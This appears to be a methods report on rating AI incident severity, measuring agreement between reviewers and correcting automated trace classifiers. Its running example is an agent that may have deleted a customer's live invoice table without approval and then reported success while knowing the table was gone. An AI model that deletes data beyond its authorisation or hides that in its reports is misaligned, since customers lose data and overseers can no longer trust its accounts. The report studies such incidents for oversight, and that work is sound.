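In the June export, each kind of harm has three grades: direct for harm that the incident itself caused, indirect for secondary harm, and inferred for harm that the rater infers from information about the incident. For the invoices, the direct harm is the missing data. An indirect harm might be a late payment, and a rater might infer that the customer had to hire an accountant even if nobody reported it. Separate grades show how much a conclusion depends on inference. On the summary score that Giudici and colleagues use, financial harm ranks fourth among the ten kinds for direct harm but first for inferred harm.

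The tracker partially blinds its severity grading. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the model first summarises the incident and lists the reported harms. In a second request, the model grades severity from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassification.

The export also has columns for the rater's confidence and for notes on missing information. Giudici and colleagues do not use these columns in their calculations, so a grade from a detailed investigation counts as much as one from a short news item. An analyst could repeat the calculation without the low-confidence grades to see whether the ranking changes.

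### Why averages of grades mislead

Severity grades are ordered labels, so grade 4 is worse than grade 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one agent has three incidents graded 1, 1 and 5, and another has three graded 2, 3 and 3. The averages are 2.3 and 2.7, so the second agent looks worse. But if the five grades stand for losses of about $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, the first agent's incidents cost about $1 million and the second's about $21,000.

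Averaging grades across kinds of harm is also misleading. One incident in the MIT data harmed an aeroplane's passengers and crew. It has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for direct malicious content. If its other eight direct grades are also 1, its average is 1.3, which makes a serious accident look trivial. Mylius does not claim that the same grade represents equally severe harm in every category, so these averages have no clear meaning.

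It is surprisingly easy to bring the average back by accident. *AI Harmonics* (2025) introduced a score meant to summarise grades without assuming equal distances between them. As Giudici and colleagues describe it, the score plots the share of incidents at or below each grade against that grade's rank, divided by the number of grades, and takes the area under the curve. Let *p*₀ to *p*₅ be the shares of incidents with grades 0 to 5. If straight lines join the points, the area is

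*p*₀ × 0.5/6 + *p*₁ × 1.5/6 + … + *p*₅ × 5.5/6 = (average grade + 0.5)/6.

This score is just the average grade, rescaled. The published figures fit the formula. If every incident had a grade of 1, the score would be 0.25, and direct environmental harm, where nearly all grades seem to be 1, scores 0.2499.

Counts are valid whatever the distance between the grades. For example, only 10 of the 1,498 incidents are graded 5 for direct financial harm. The share of incidents at or above a chosen grade works equally well.

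### When nobody reported any harm

Reports often don't mention a particular kind of harm, but the rater still has to enter a value. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. In the June export, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm. Some probably involved small losses, but in many others nobody may have asked about money. The older CSET field for deaths has a similar flaw because coders enter "false" whenever they have no evidence that anyone died.

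These entries can affect which harms look important. Giudici and colleagues also calculate an index of how unevenly incidents are spread across the five positive grades. With three sets of grades, the index reaches about 0.4619 if every incident has the same grade. Environmental harm scores 0.4612, the highest of the ten kinds, because nearly all its grades are 1, the grade that appears to include harm nobody reported. Giudici and colleagues suggest that high scores may identify harms that deserve closer examination, though they warn that a high score doesn't by itself mean greater severity. I would not use this index to set priorities until someone has separated the unreported harms from the negligible ones.

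A better form would have three entries besides the severity grades: "none found after a check", "not reported" and "not applicable". Analysts can treat the first as zero, but the second is missing data. The third would cover, for example, privacy harm in an accident that involved no personal data.

### How hospitals grade medication errors

Hospitals have long used a medication error index that recognizes that staff may have to establish that no harm occurred. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, a US body, publishes the index, and the current version is NCC MERP (2022). The last column below adapts the index's categories to customers' data.

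| Category | Medication error | Counterpart for customer data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | An agent has needless permission to delete live tables |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | The database refuses the command |
| C | The error reached the patient but caused no harm | The agent deletes a table that the customer no longer uses |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | Staff restore the table before the customer needs it |
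| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | The customer loses access until staff restore a backup |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or prolonged one | Staff spend days rebuilding the data from other records |
| G | Permanent harm | Some data are gone for good |
| H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life | The customer needs emergency help to stay in business |
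| I | The error may have contributed to or caused death | The customer goes out of business |

Category D is especially useful for AI incidents because the index counts the work of checking for harm as a consequence of the error, even if the check finds that the customer lost nothing.

The index also doesn't require proof of cause, since most of its harm categories cover errors that "may have contributed to" the outcome. Reviewers of the invoices can therefore grade the loss now, without knowing whether the agent or the script caused it. But a trivial error shortly before a death can end up in the worst category, so readers need the ruling on cause to interpret a grade.

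Even this index mixes harm with other factors. An error goes into category H if the patient needs resuscitation but recovers fully, which ranks it above an error that causes permanent harm (category G). *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) points out that the index accounts for both harm and cost, and that readers could interpret some categories as substantially similar.

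### Reporting a range

When the extent of harm is unknown, reviewers should list the accounts of the event that fit the evidence, grade the harm in each, and report the lowest and highest grades. NCC MERP (2001) makes this fairly easy because its yes-or-no questions lead a reviewer to a category. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know whether the harm was temporary can follow both answers to that question and report the category or categories they lead to.

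A severity range would have worked well for the deletion of PocketOS's database. While the hosting provider thought it could not recover the data, the range would have run from serious disruption, which was proven, to permanent loss, which was possible. When the provider restored the data, reviewers could have lowered the top of the range without retracting any claim of proven harm.

Analysts can also combine severity ranges without averaging them. Suppose a company has 20 incidents. Five have ranges entirely at G or above, nine have ranges entirely below G, and six have ranges that cross the boundary. Between 5 and 11 incidents, or 25 to 55 per cent, are therefore at G or above. If the company treated unknown harm as no harm, it would report 25 per cent and hide the fact that the share could be as high as 55 per cent.

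The lower end of a severity estimate should count only confirmed harm to real users, leaving out safety tests and unconfirmed allegations. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a hard lower bound because the true total can't be smaller. Applying this approach to 12 matching database entries for 2025, they estimate that US users had between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. But three of those entries describe safety tests that elicited the responses, and others may rest on unconfirmed allegations.

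The upper end has the opposite problem, because almost anything could have happened during the agent's missing 40 minutes, including the theft of the customer's data. An upper end that covered every possibility would nearly always be the top grade, so reviewers need a rule for which possibilities count. For instance, they could include an outcome only if they can describe how it would have happened, nothing in the record contradicts it, and they give it at least a 5 per cent chance. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but the company should set it before anyone reads the file.

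### The worst credible outcome

Some organisations rate an event by the worst that could credibly have happened. This makes them less likely to understate severity, since early reports often miss harm that emerges later. It also stops a company from ignoring a dangerous fault because a customer was lucky. If two agents each delete the same kind of table for different customers, and only one customer has a working backup, the agents' conduct is equally worrying.

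However, this kind of rating also depends on how many further consequences the reviewer imagines. One reviewer might consider only the missing invoices, while another reasons that the customer can't collect its debts, misses its payroll and closes. If a company's reviewers think like the second, most of its incidents will be in category I, and the scale will no longer help it decide which to investigate first. Differences in severity ratings between agents may also reflect who reviewed their incidents.

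*Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of feeding prescriptions for sick newborns and children, shows how to limit differences in what raters imagine. Three senior specialists from other hospitals rated each error as if it had reached the patient, so they all imagined the same change to the facts. They had written instructions and did not know who the patients were or what had happened to them. If at least two agreed on a category, that became the rating. If all three differed, the researchers dropped the error from the analysis and discussed it separately. I think it would have been better to keep those errors and report the lowest and highest ratings, because cases that divide experts are unlikely to be typical.

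The medication study used categories C to I for potential harm, although the index defines them by actual outcomes. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections*, a study from Pakistan, also cites the index but sorts errors into minor, moderate and severe by the harm they could cause, so a "severe" error may have harmed nobody. Anyone who uses one scale for both actual and potential harm should label each rating "actual" or "potential".

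### Grading the missing invoices

The reviewers grade the invoices case using the adapted table for harm and METR's two axes for the agent's conduct. To assess potential harm, they change one fact and suppose that the customer doesn't look for its invoices until after the company's backups have expired, 30 days later. The customer is still trading and has asked only for its data back, so the reviewers give H and I less than a 5 per cent chance in both the actual and the changed case.

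| What they rate | Lowest grade the evidence proves | Highest grade it permits | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | E: the customer lost access overnight | G: some or all invoices are gone for good | Restoring the backup; asking the customer for copies |
| Potential harm | F: staff rebuild the invoices from other people's copies | G: nobody has enough copies | Finding out who else keeps the invoices |
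| Overreach | None: the script or an engineer sent the command, or somebody approved it | The agent knowingly deleted a live table without approval | The disk copy of the lost trace |
| Deception | None: the agent did not know about the deletion when it reported success | The agent knew that the table was gone and hid it | The trace from 14:50 to 14:55 |

The restart matters for the last row because it erased what the agent had recorded since 14:10. The agent may therefore have honestly reported success at 14:55 even if it was the one that deleted the table. The surviving trace should show whether it listed the tables again before it sent the report. If it did, and the invoices were missing from the list, the reviewers would still need to consider whether it noticed.

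The agent's account already had permission to delete the table, so nothing in the file suggests that the agent subverted security to do it. The highest overreach grade it could receive is therefore well below the top of METR's scale, even if the customer never recovers any of the invoices.

Suppose the company then restores the backup and finds every invoice except 12 that arrived on the afternoon of the deletion. The actual harm is G if the customer has no copies of those 12, and E if it can supply them in an hour. The ratings for overreach and deception stay the same, because the backup contains no evidence about what the agent knew.

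## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Three engineers rated the missing invoices case after reading one file. Before the company relies on such ratings for a whole year's incidents, it should check whether other competent people would give the same ones. The usual method is to have two or more reviewers rate the same cases separately, compare their ratings before anyone discusses them, and summarise the agreement as one number. The choice of statistic matters because the most popular one, kappa, can drop from 0.84 to 0.29 while the reviewers agree on the same share of cases.

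### Kappa when failures are rare

The simplest measure is *p*ₐ, the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. It flatters them when one verdict is very common, since two people who called every run sound without reading anything would always agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

To find the chance agreement, *p*ₑ, suppose that each reviewer keeps their overall rate of "failure" verdicts but hands them out at random. If the first reviewer calls a share *p*₁ of cases failures and the second a share *p*₂, then

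*p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose two reviewers rule on 100 cases. The table shows one set where failures are rare and another where they make up about half the cases.

| | Both say "failure" | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures rare | 2 | 4 | 4 | 90 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Failures common | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

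In the first row, each reviewer calls 6 of the 100 cases failures. Chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. In the second row, each reviewer calls half the cases failures, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.84.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this the kappa paradox and suggests an alternative, the AC1 statistic devised by Kilem Gwet. AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for *K* possible verdicts, where π*ₖ* is the share of all ratings that give verdict *k*:

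*p*ₑ = (1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ π*ₖ*(1 − π*ₖ*).

With two verdicts, the chance agreement in AC1 is 2π(1 − π), which cannot exceed 0.5. In the first row, it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113. AC1 is therefore (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

Kappa falls when failures are rare, even if the reviewers are just as careful. Suppose that each reviewer misjudges 4 per cent of failures and 4 per cent of sound runs, and that their errors are independent. Kappa is 0.85 if half the runs are failures, but 0.46 if only 4 per cent are. The drop seems unfair as a measure of care, but flags have also become much less trustworthy, because half the runs each reviewer flags are now sound.

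AC1 stays high in both situations because it mostly rewards agreement on sound runs. If the first reviewer in the rare-failure example stopped reading and called all 100 cases sound, while the second still flagged six, kappa would fall to 0 but AC1 would rise from 0.91 to 0.94. An AC1 of 0.91 therefore doesn't show that a company's reviewers can recognise a rare failure.

A more direct figure for that purpose is the agreement on failures alone. If both reviewers flag *a* cases, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them flags, it is

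2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

In the first row this gives 4/12, so when one reviewer calls a run a failure, the other agrees only a third of the time. For sound runs the figure is 180/188, or 96 per cent. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate all of these measures.

Rare failures also make kappa imprecise, because only ten of the 100 cases in the first row provide evidence about agreement on failures. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.07 to 0.65 for that row, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the second. A company can narrow the interval by including more suspected failures in the agreement study. But this makes the sample more like the second row and raises kappa, so the company must report how it chose the cases.

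Many papers describe kappa in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed: 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. The bands don't apply to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which used diagnoses of personality disorders, one pair of raters scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1 for the same diagnoses, which would be "moderate" and "substantial" agreement respectively.

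### Severity grades and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits a verdict of "failure" or "no failure" but not a severity scale. Two reviewers who grade a loss as minor and severe disagree more than two who grade it as minor and moderate. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ).

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first reviewer puts in grade *i* and the second puts in grade *j*. *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty, which is zero when the grades match.

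For example, two pairs of reviewers each grade 60 incidents as minor, moderate or severe, and every reviewer uses each grade 20 times. Each pair disagrees on 16 incidents. The first pair's disagreements are all one grade apart, while the second pair's are all between minor and severe.

| Disagreements | Ordinary kappa | Penalty equals the number of grades apart | Penalty equals its square |
|---|---|---|---|
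| All one grade apart | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All two grades apart | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Weighted kappa distinguishes the two pairs, but its value depends heavily on the penalties. Choosing them means deciding how far apart the grades are, which an ordered scale does not specify. The company should therefore fix the penalties before anyone rates a case and publish them with the result.

Kappa also needs both reviewers to rate every case. In practice, reviewers fall ill, join late or step aside because they worked on the system. Krippendorff's alpha copes with such gaps and works with any number of reviewers. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

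α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the sum of one value for each case with at least two ratings, divided by *n*, the total number of ratings on those cases. A case's value is the number of pairs of reviewers who disagree on it, counted in both directions, divided by one less than the number of ratings it received. *D*ₑ is the share of pairs that would disagree if someone shuffled the *n* ratings across the cases. For a severity scale, both calculations can include penalties, as in weighted kappa.

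| Case | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| 2 | No failure | No failure | – |
| 3 | Failure | No failure | No failure |
| 4 | No failure | – | No failure |
| 5 | – | Failure | – |

Case 5 drops out because it has only one rating. That leaves ten ratings, four of "failure" and six of "no failure". Only case 3 contains disagreement. Two pairs of its ratings differ, which makes four when counted in both directions, and dividing by 3 − 1 gives 2. So *D*ₒ is 2/10, or 0.20. *D*ₑ is (2 × 4 × 6)/(10 × 9), or 0.53, and alpha is about 0.63.

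Blank ratings are harmless if they are unrelated to the cases. If reviewers skip the files they find hard, alpha describes only the easier ones. A verdict of "undetermined" creates the same problem when an analyst enters it as a blank. Suppose two reviewers rule on 100 cases. They agree on 20 failures, 40 non-failures and 10 undetermined cases. In another 26 cases, only one of them gives a definite verdict, and in the last four they give opposite ones. With "undetermined" as a third category, kappa is about 0.52. If the analyst drops every case in which either reviewer chose it, 64 cases remain and kappa rises to about 0.86. When records are incomplete, reviewers also have to decide whether a case can be settled, so the agreement measure must include their disagreements about that.

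### Agreement in recent AI studies

Published figures range from 0.24 to a perfect 1.00, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers ran their studies.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways teams of AI agents fail. Three annotators first applied a draft of the list to five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They then reworded, merged, split and deleted categories until they agreed, and tested the new version on more traces. After three rounds and 15 traces, kappa was 0.88. It was 0.79 on systems and benchmarks that were not used to write the definitions.

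Experienced people can disagree badly when they use plausible but untested definitions, as the early score of 0.24 shows. The 0.88 came from three people who had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, so a new team with only the written definitions may do worse. The 0.79 is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar material. All these scores come from traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines, while investigators sometimes have only fragments.

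*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports a similar result for 156 serious incidents from Microsoft's own outage records, sorted into four types of root cause. Two raters tested a rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it, and then five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. To check the labels, the team relabelled 31 incidents chosen at random, roughly six from each engineer. Kappa was 0.89, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.75 to 1.00. The paper gives raw agreement as about 90 per cent, but if the sample resembled the full set, where around 60 per cent of incidents were in one category, a kappa of 0.89 would require raw agreement of about 94 per cent, or 29 of the 31.

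One of the rules can raise agreement without making the classifications more accurate. When an incident had several contributing causes, raters chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Anyone can follow that rule consistently, but the order may reflect only how an engineer happened to write the summary.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00. An outside engineer classified 20 incidents without seeing Bajaj's labels and matched all of them. The result proves little. With only 20 incidents, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 86 per cent, which would put kappa at about 0.82. The sample contained no real incident from one of the six classes. The engineer also wrote a paper that Bajaj cites, as Bajaj discloses, so the two may already have thought about failures in similar ways.

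The raters worked from short descriptions that may have revealed the answer. In one case, both chose the evaluation class because a gap in the evaluation data was "the named cause". Reviewers of the missing invoices would also agree easily if the cause were written in the file. The second rater flagged four of the 20 incidents as ambiguous, though both raters resolved all four the same way. This is mildly encouraging, but four cases are far too few to show how strangers would resolve such ambiguities.

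Agreement was lower in a larger study of public reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which AI had harmed or endangered children. Two coders separately labelled a random sample of 150, and the researchers measured agreement before the coders discussed their labels.

| What the coders recorded | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
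| Category of harm | Alpha | 0.73 |
| Main type of failure | Alpha | 0.67 |
| Flag for a plausible worst case | Kappa | 0.58 |

By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding about types of failure as provisional. One of the hardest distinctions for coders was between breaking the norms of a setting and breaking governance rules. Those two labels cover 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so the difficulty affects nearly half of the collection. Coders agreed least on the worst-case flag, which they used when they could not confirm from a report whether the harm had fully occurred.

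Experts can also disagree about complete transcripts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how AI agents coordinate, four expert annotators judged whether the agents' work was properly grounded. Their agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

Some widely visible work has no figure for agreement between reviewers. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared that ranking with thousands of incidents that language models had labelled. One reviewer checked 1,200 incidents and overrode the models' consensus on 553 of them, or 46 per cent. Before seeing the models' votes, the reviewer had disagreed with the consensus 75 per cent of the time.

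If that 75 per cent applies to all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least 347 cases after seeing it. The reviewer may have realised they had missed something, or may have deferred to the models. Having a second person label the same incidents blind would help to show which. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer the central limitation of their work. They published the blind label, the consensus and the final ruling for every incident, so others can examine each change.

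### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Because reviewers of the same incomplete file can share a mistake, even perfect agreement does not show that they are right.

Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. A study can reach a high score by including many clear-cut cases, which can easily happen by accident when well-documented incidents are the easiest to collect. The company should therefore report agreement separately for complete and incomplete records. In the invented figures below, when the two reviewers disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who says "failure".

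| Records | Both say "failure" | Split | Both say "no failure" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 complete | 30 | 4 | 46 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 20 incomplete | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.00 |
| All 100 | 35 | 14 | 51 | 86% | 0.71 |

The combined kappa of 0.71 falls in Landis and Koch's "substantial" band, but on incomplete records the reviewers agreed no more than they would have by chance. The second row is therefore the relevant one for the missing invoices. It covers only 20 cases, and its interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so the company would need more incomplete records before it could say much about them.

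Incomplete records may also come from harder incidents, for instance when a crash both confused the agent and erased its trace. To separate the effect of missing data from that of difficulty, the company could take complete records and cut a 40-minute gap in each. One group of reviewers would rule on the full files and another on the cut ones. The fall in agreement would measure the gap's effect. The experiment would also measure the fall in accuracy, because someone can establish the right verdicts from the full files.

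### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When nobody can establish the right verdicts, a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 can still estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity from the pattern of agreement alone. It assumes that every case has one true status and that, once we know this status, the reviewers' errors are independent. If two reviewers nearly always agree and a third often differs from both, the third is probably making the mistakes.

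Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that case *i* is a real failure. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess for each *q*ᵢ, such as the share of reviewers who called the case a failure.
2. Use these guesses to estimate the overall failure rate, π, as the average of the *q*ᵢ. Estimate each reviewer's sensitivity as the sum of *q*ᵢ over the cases they flagged, divided by the sum over all the cases they rated. Estimate specificity in the same way, using 1 − *q*ᵢ and the cases they cleared.
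3. Use π and the reviewers' error rates to recalculate every *q*ᵢ by Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

To see what the third step does, suppose the current estimate of π is 10 per cent. Two reviewers have a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and a third has 60 and 80 per cent. The first and third flag a case, and the second clears it. The two possibilities have these weights:

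failure: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.0054

no failure: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.00855.

The probability of a failure is 0.0054/(0.0054 + 0.00855), or about 39 per cent. A majority vote would have classified the case as a failure, but the third reviewer flags so many sound runs that their vote is weak evidence. If a reviewer did not rate a case, the calculation leaves out that reviewer's factor.

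The method needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers choosing between two verdicts produce four counts, only three of which are independent because the four must add up to the total. The model has five unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates for each reviewer. With three reviewers, there are seven independent counts and seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns but not to test whether the reviewers' errors are independent. The user must also assume that reviewers are usually right, because the model would fit the data equally well if the two verdicts were swapped and reviewers were usually wrong.

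Incomplete records can violate the model's assumption that reviewers err independently, because the same missing entries can mislead all of them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs are real failures, but 40 of them have lost the only entries that showed the failure, so all three reviewers rule "no failure". Each reviewer independently catches 90 per cent of the other 60 failures, and nobody ever flags a sound run. Because the 40 hidden failures receive the same rulings as sound runs, the model will estimate a failure rate of about 6 per cent and a sensitivity of about 90 per cent for each reviewer, when the true figures are 10 and 54 per cent.

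The company needs someone with different evidence rather than more reviewers. For example, an engineer could compare backups from before and after each run. Checking even a small random sample of runs this way would reveal failures that no analysis of the reviewers' votes could find.

### When several readings are reasonable

The Dawid-Skene model treats every minority vote as a possible error, and often it is one. A reviewer overlooks a line in the server log, misreads a time or rules on the last file of the day without finishing it. Reviewers usually correct such a mistake as soon as someone points it out. Careless reviewers also tend to contradict themselves, so giving them the same file again a few weeks later is a good test. The company can deal with carelessness through training, shorter sessions or a second reading.

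Other disagreements remain after full discussion because the definition allows more than one answer. Jiao and colleagues describe a detection system at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. They recorded unreliable detection as the main failure, but they also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, and they attributed the incident's severity to this procedure. An equally careful coder could choose poor oversight instead. Lambros and Wilson point out that a deepfake video spreading political lies fits three of their categories: misinformation, use of AI as a weapon, and an attack through images or sound.

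Reasonable disagreements tend to cluster at the same few boundaries between categories, while careless ones are more scattered. They are easier to tell apart when reviewers cite the evidence and the part of the definition behind each ruling. If two reviewers cite the same log entry but rely on different wording in the definition, more training will mainly teach one to adopt the other's reading. It would be better to allow several labels per incident, or to rewrite the definition and rate the old cases again. If neither is practical, the company should publish how the reviewers were divided.

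Many teams settle disagreements by discussion and keep only the agreed label, so later users cannot tell a unanimous ruling from one reached after long discussion. Keeping each reviewer's first ruling as well preserves that information and takes almost no extra work.

In the invoices case, suppose two engineers give a probability of 0.9 that nobody authorised the deletion, and the third gives 0.3. All three have read the request to merge duplicate customers. The first two think an action is authorised only if someone approved it specifically, while the third thinks the request covered any deletion the agent reasonably believed the merge required. The average is 0.7, but none of the engineers holds that view and no log could confirm it. The company has to decide what "authorised" means and then ask all three again.

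## Automated classifiers and how to correct for their errors

Engineers can debate how to classify one ambiguous incident, but they can't read every trace an agent produces in a year. In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people marked the failures in 115 failed agent runs, taking about 22 minutes per trace. At that pace, 10,000 runs would take one person about 3,700 hours. The usual alternative is a classifier, typically a language model with written instructions. Classifiers also make mistakes, which a company has to measure and correct for when it estimates a failure rate.

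### From trace to label

Many traces are too long for a model to take in at once, so the first step is to split them. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 traces of agents doing web research and repairing software. The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, or word fragments, and the longest research trace had 7.5 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, could take in only 200,000 at once. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR handled long traces by searching one window of text at a time.

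Splitting a log can separate an action from the facts that explain it. If an engineer approves a deletion in the second piece and the agent carries it out in the ninth, a model given only the ninth piece will classify the deletion as unauthorised. Each piece should therefore come with the original request, the agent's permissions and a running list of approvals.

The model then applies a rubric, which is the case definition broken into narrow questions. For the database agent, these might be "Does this piece contain a command that deletes a table?" and "Did the agent create that table itself?" Vague instructions make errors more likely. *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4, now an old model, to sort press-reported incidents. GPT-4 sometimes made up its own categories, but it kept to the given list more closely once the prompt spelled out each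 step. A short program can also reject any label outside the list.

Barke and colleagues also generate rules that a program or a second model can check. In one run, a shopping agent looked up a product and reported 11 T-shirt options. A rule recounted the options in the tool's response and compared the two numbers. A similar rule for the database agent could require a passing test result earlier in the trace whenever the agent reports that all tests pass. The judge model receives a list of broken rules with the evidence for each. On one set of traces, the judge found the decisive step in 32 per cent of cases without the list and 47 per cent with it. On the longest traces, the share fell from 32 to 25 per cent with the list, so weak or mistakenly flagged violations can mislead the judge.

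For each finding, the model should return a label, the words in the trace that support it, their position and a confidence score. A program can then check that the quoted words appear at that position, which catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the label.

People then review the doubtful cases, so the pipeline needs a way to identify them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes classifying each incident three times and keeping the categories that appeared at least twice. Lambros and Wilson had three different models label 6,639 incidents and treated disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. Repeating a classification reduces random errors, but a model that misapplies the rubric will probably do so every time. Different models can also make the same mistake, and the reviewer in Lambros and Wilson's study often overrode the models' consensus.

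The instructions should also include a default for uncertain cases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a model to identify records from different databases that report the same incident, with instructions to keep records separate when the match is uncertain, because erasing an incident through a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate. The equivalent default for an incomplete trace is "undetermined".

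The final count has to include people's decisions on the doubtful cases. *DisaBench* (2026), a study of language models' harms to disabled people, shows how much this can matter, although its annotators were human. Two annotators agreed on 382 of 525 items and found 17.5 per cent of those harmful. A further rater judged the 143 disputed items and found 57 (40 per cent) harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6 per cent. Dropping the disputed items would have understated the harm rate by about a quarter.

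### How accurate are they?

Much of automated trace analysis's poor reputation comes from results in 2025. The best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type of error and its location 18 per cent of the time on the research traces and 5 per cent on the software traces. Three of the eight models could not process the full context. Those models are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. Accuracy also fell as traces grew longer, and that effect may persist in newer models.

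Barke and colleagues asked a newer model, GPT-5, to identify the step at which a run first became unrecoverable. The table gives their system's best results.

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Exact step | Within five steps | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29 | 36 | 54% | 84% | 40% |
| Diagnosis of faults in live services | 42 | 3 | 83% | 100% | 60% |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32% | 51% | 37% |

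The 83 per cent is less impressive because a random guess in a three-step run is right a third of the time. For the retail runs, the system would in most cases give an investigator who already knows that something failed a useful place to start reading. But all 115 runs were failures, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the system would find fault with a sound run, and a company could not use these figures to correct a failure rate.

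The answer key is also debatable. The 44 web and file runs came from an older dataset whose annotators had already marked a failure step in each run, and the two teams chose the same step in only 16. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since Barke and colleagues ignore errors the agent later recovers from. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that experts often disagree about which step caused a failure, and that repeated answers from one model disagree in a similar pattern. Investigators may therefore find several candidate steps, with a reason for each, more useful than a single step.

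Classifiers do better when they only have to name a type of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for narrow ones, measured against labels that people had settled. These are F1 scores, which balance missed labels against wrong ones. The human annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.82 and 0.73, but that is a different measure, Jaccard overlap, which divides the labels that both people chose by the labels that either chose. For two sets of labels with overlap *J*,

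F1 = 2*J* / (1 + *J*).

The human figures therefore correspond to F1 scores of roughly 0.90 and 0.84. The conversion is approximate for averages, but it suggests that the classifier matched but did not exceed human consistency.

Press reports are shorter than traces and leave more out. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten cases from the AI Incident Database. Several models matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on the severity of harm, the type of risk and its cause. On severity that was a low bar, since the experts' weighted kappa was 0.31. On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than expected by chance.

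The comparison also favours the models, because MIT scored the two experts against each other but scored each model against the consensus the experts reached after discussion. Suppose two experts agree on six cases out of ten, and their consensus matches each of them on two of the other four. Each expert then matches the consensus on eight cases. A model that matches it on seven therefore scores higher than the experts did against each other, but lower than either expert would against the consensus.

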